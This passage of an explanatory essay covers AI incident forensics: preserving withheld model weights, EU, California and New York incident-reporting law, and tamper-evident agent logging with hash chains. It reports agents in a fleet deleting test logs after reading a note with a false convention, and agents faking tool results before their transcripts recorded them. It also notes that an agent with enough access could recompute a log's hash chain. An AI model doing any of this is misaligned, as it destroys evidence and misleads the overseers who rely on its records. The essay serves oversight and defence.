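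This is a reasonable case for what OpenAI did. Some critics asked why the company locked out even its own researchers, who might have learned how the behaviour arose. But OpenAI kept the encrypted weights, so it can still run the tests if it builds an environment it trusts. Deleting the weights would have made those tests impossible. In the meantime, researchers can run a related but less capable model on the same tasks, with a simulated package store and no real network. The results would be weaker evidence, because the flaw may exist only in the withdrawn model.

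### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a rule about preserving evidence of a cause. Under Article 73(6), the provider of a high-risk AI system must investigate without delay after reporting a serious incident. However, it must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

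Trying different fixes on different groups of instances, as suggested earlier, is an investigation that alters the system, so a provider covered by the article would probably have to tell the authorities first. The article is less clear about a purge or rollback meant only to stop harm, because the restriction mentions only investigations. A snapshot would preserve the original evidence in either case, but it would not remove any duty to inform the authorities.

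The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the high-risk rules on which it depends. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then the duty will have little practical effect, and even afterwards an ordinary fleet of coding agents would probably not count as high-risk. The high-risk rules also require automatic logs to be kept for at least six months, which might not have been long enough for Anthropic's January case.

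California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Both laws cover severe harm or loss of control, so developers would not normally have to report a fleet that deleted test logs.

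These deadlines govern when a company must report, not which records it must keep. In the United States, a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit generally has a separate duty to preserve relevant evidence. Even 15 days may be too short for a reliable diagnosis. Wijk and colleagues learned of the faked tool results during their third visit, which began 17 days after the first. An early report should therefore describe what happened and what the company has preserved, and leave the cause open if the evidence is inconclusive.

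### Better records before the next incident

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 71 works on how to trace what agents do, suggests representing each run as a graph rather than just a list of the agent's actions. Each point in the graph is either a piece of information, such as a message or a tool's output, or a step, such as a search or a command. Labelled links show how the points relate.

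The links should distinguish what influenced an action from what justified it. When an instance reads the note containing the false convention and deletes its logs, the note caused the deletion, even though it was never good evidence that the project wanted logs deleted. Investigators need the links that show influence to identify contagion, and a record limited to the sources an agent cites could omit the note.

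The survey also examines how a system produced each record and how well it protects the record against later changes. Few of the reviewed works report any such protection, and none of the reviewed benchmarks tests the whole chain from source to action. The survey covers only a selection of the field, so other work may fill some of these gaps, and no second person independently checked the coding.

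A fleet operator could start by giving each instance its own credential. OpenAI's agents shared one set of credentials for the package store before the July rebuild, which makes it hard for a store to record who wrote what. On the later board, agents chose their own names, and by the end of 13 July only 19 had published keys that let others verify their messages. Wijk and colleagues found about 430 validly signed messages among more than 70,000 messages and files. They had to search the transcripts to find out who wrote the rest.

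Operators can also make changes to a log detectable with a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a piece of data, and even a small change to the data produces a different one. Each new fingerprint covers both the latest record and the fingerprint before it:

Fingerprint of record i = hash(fingerprint of record i − 1, record i)

If someone alters record 50, its fingerprint and every later one stop matching. The operator has to keep a recent fingerprint somewhere the agents cannot write to, or an agent with enough access could recalculate the whole chain.

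To catch faked tool results, the operator has to compare the transcript with a log from a machine that the agent does not control, such as the server that received the command. A hash chain would not have exposed the fakes in OpenAI's transcripts, because it detects only changes made after recording, and the agents falsified the results before the transcript recorded them.
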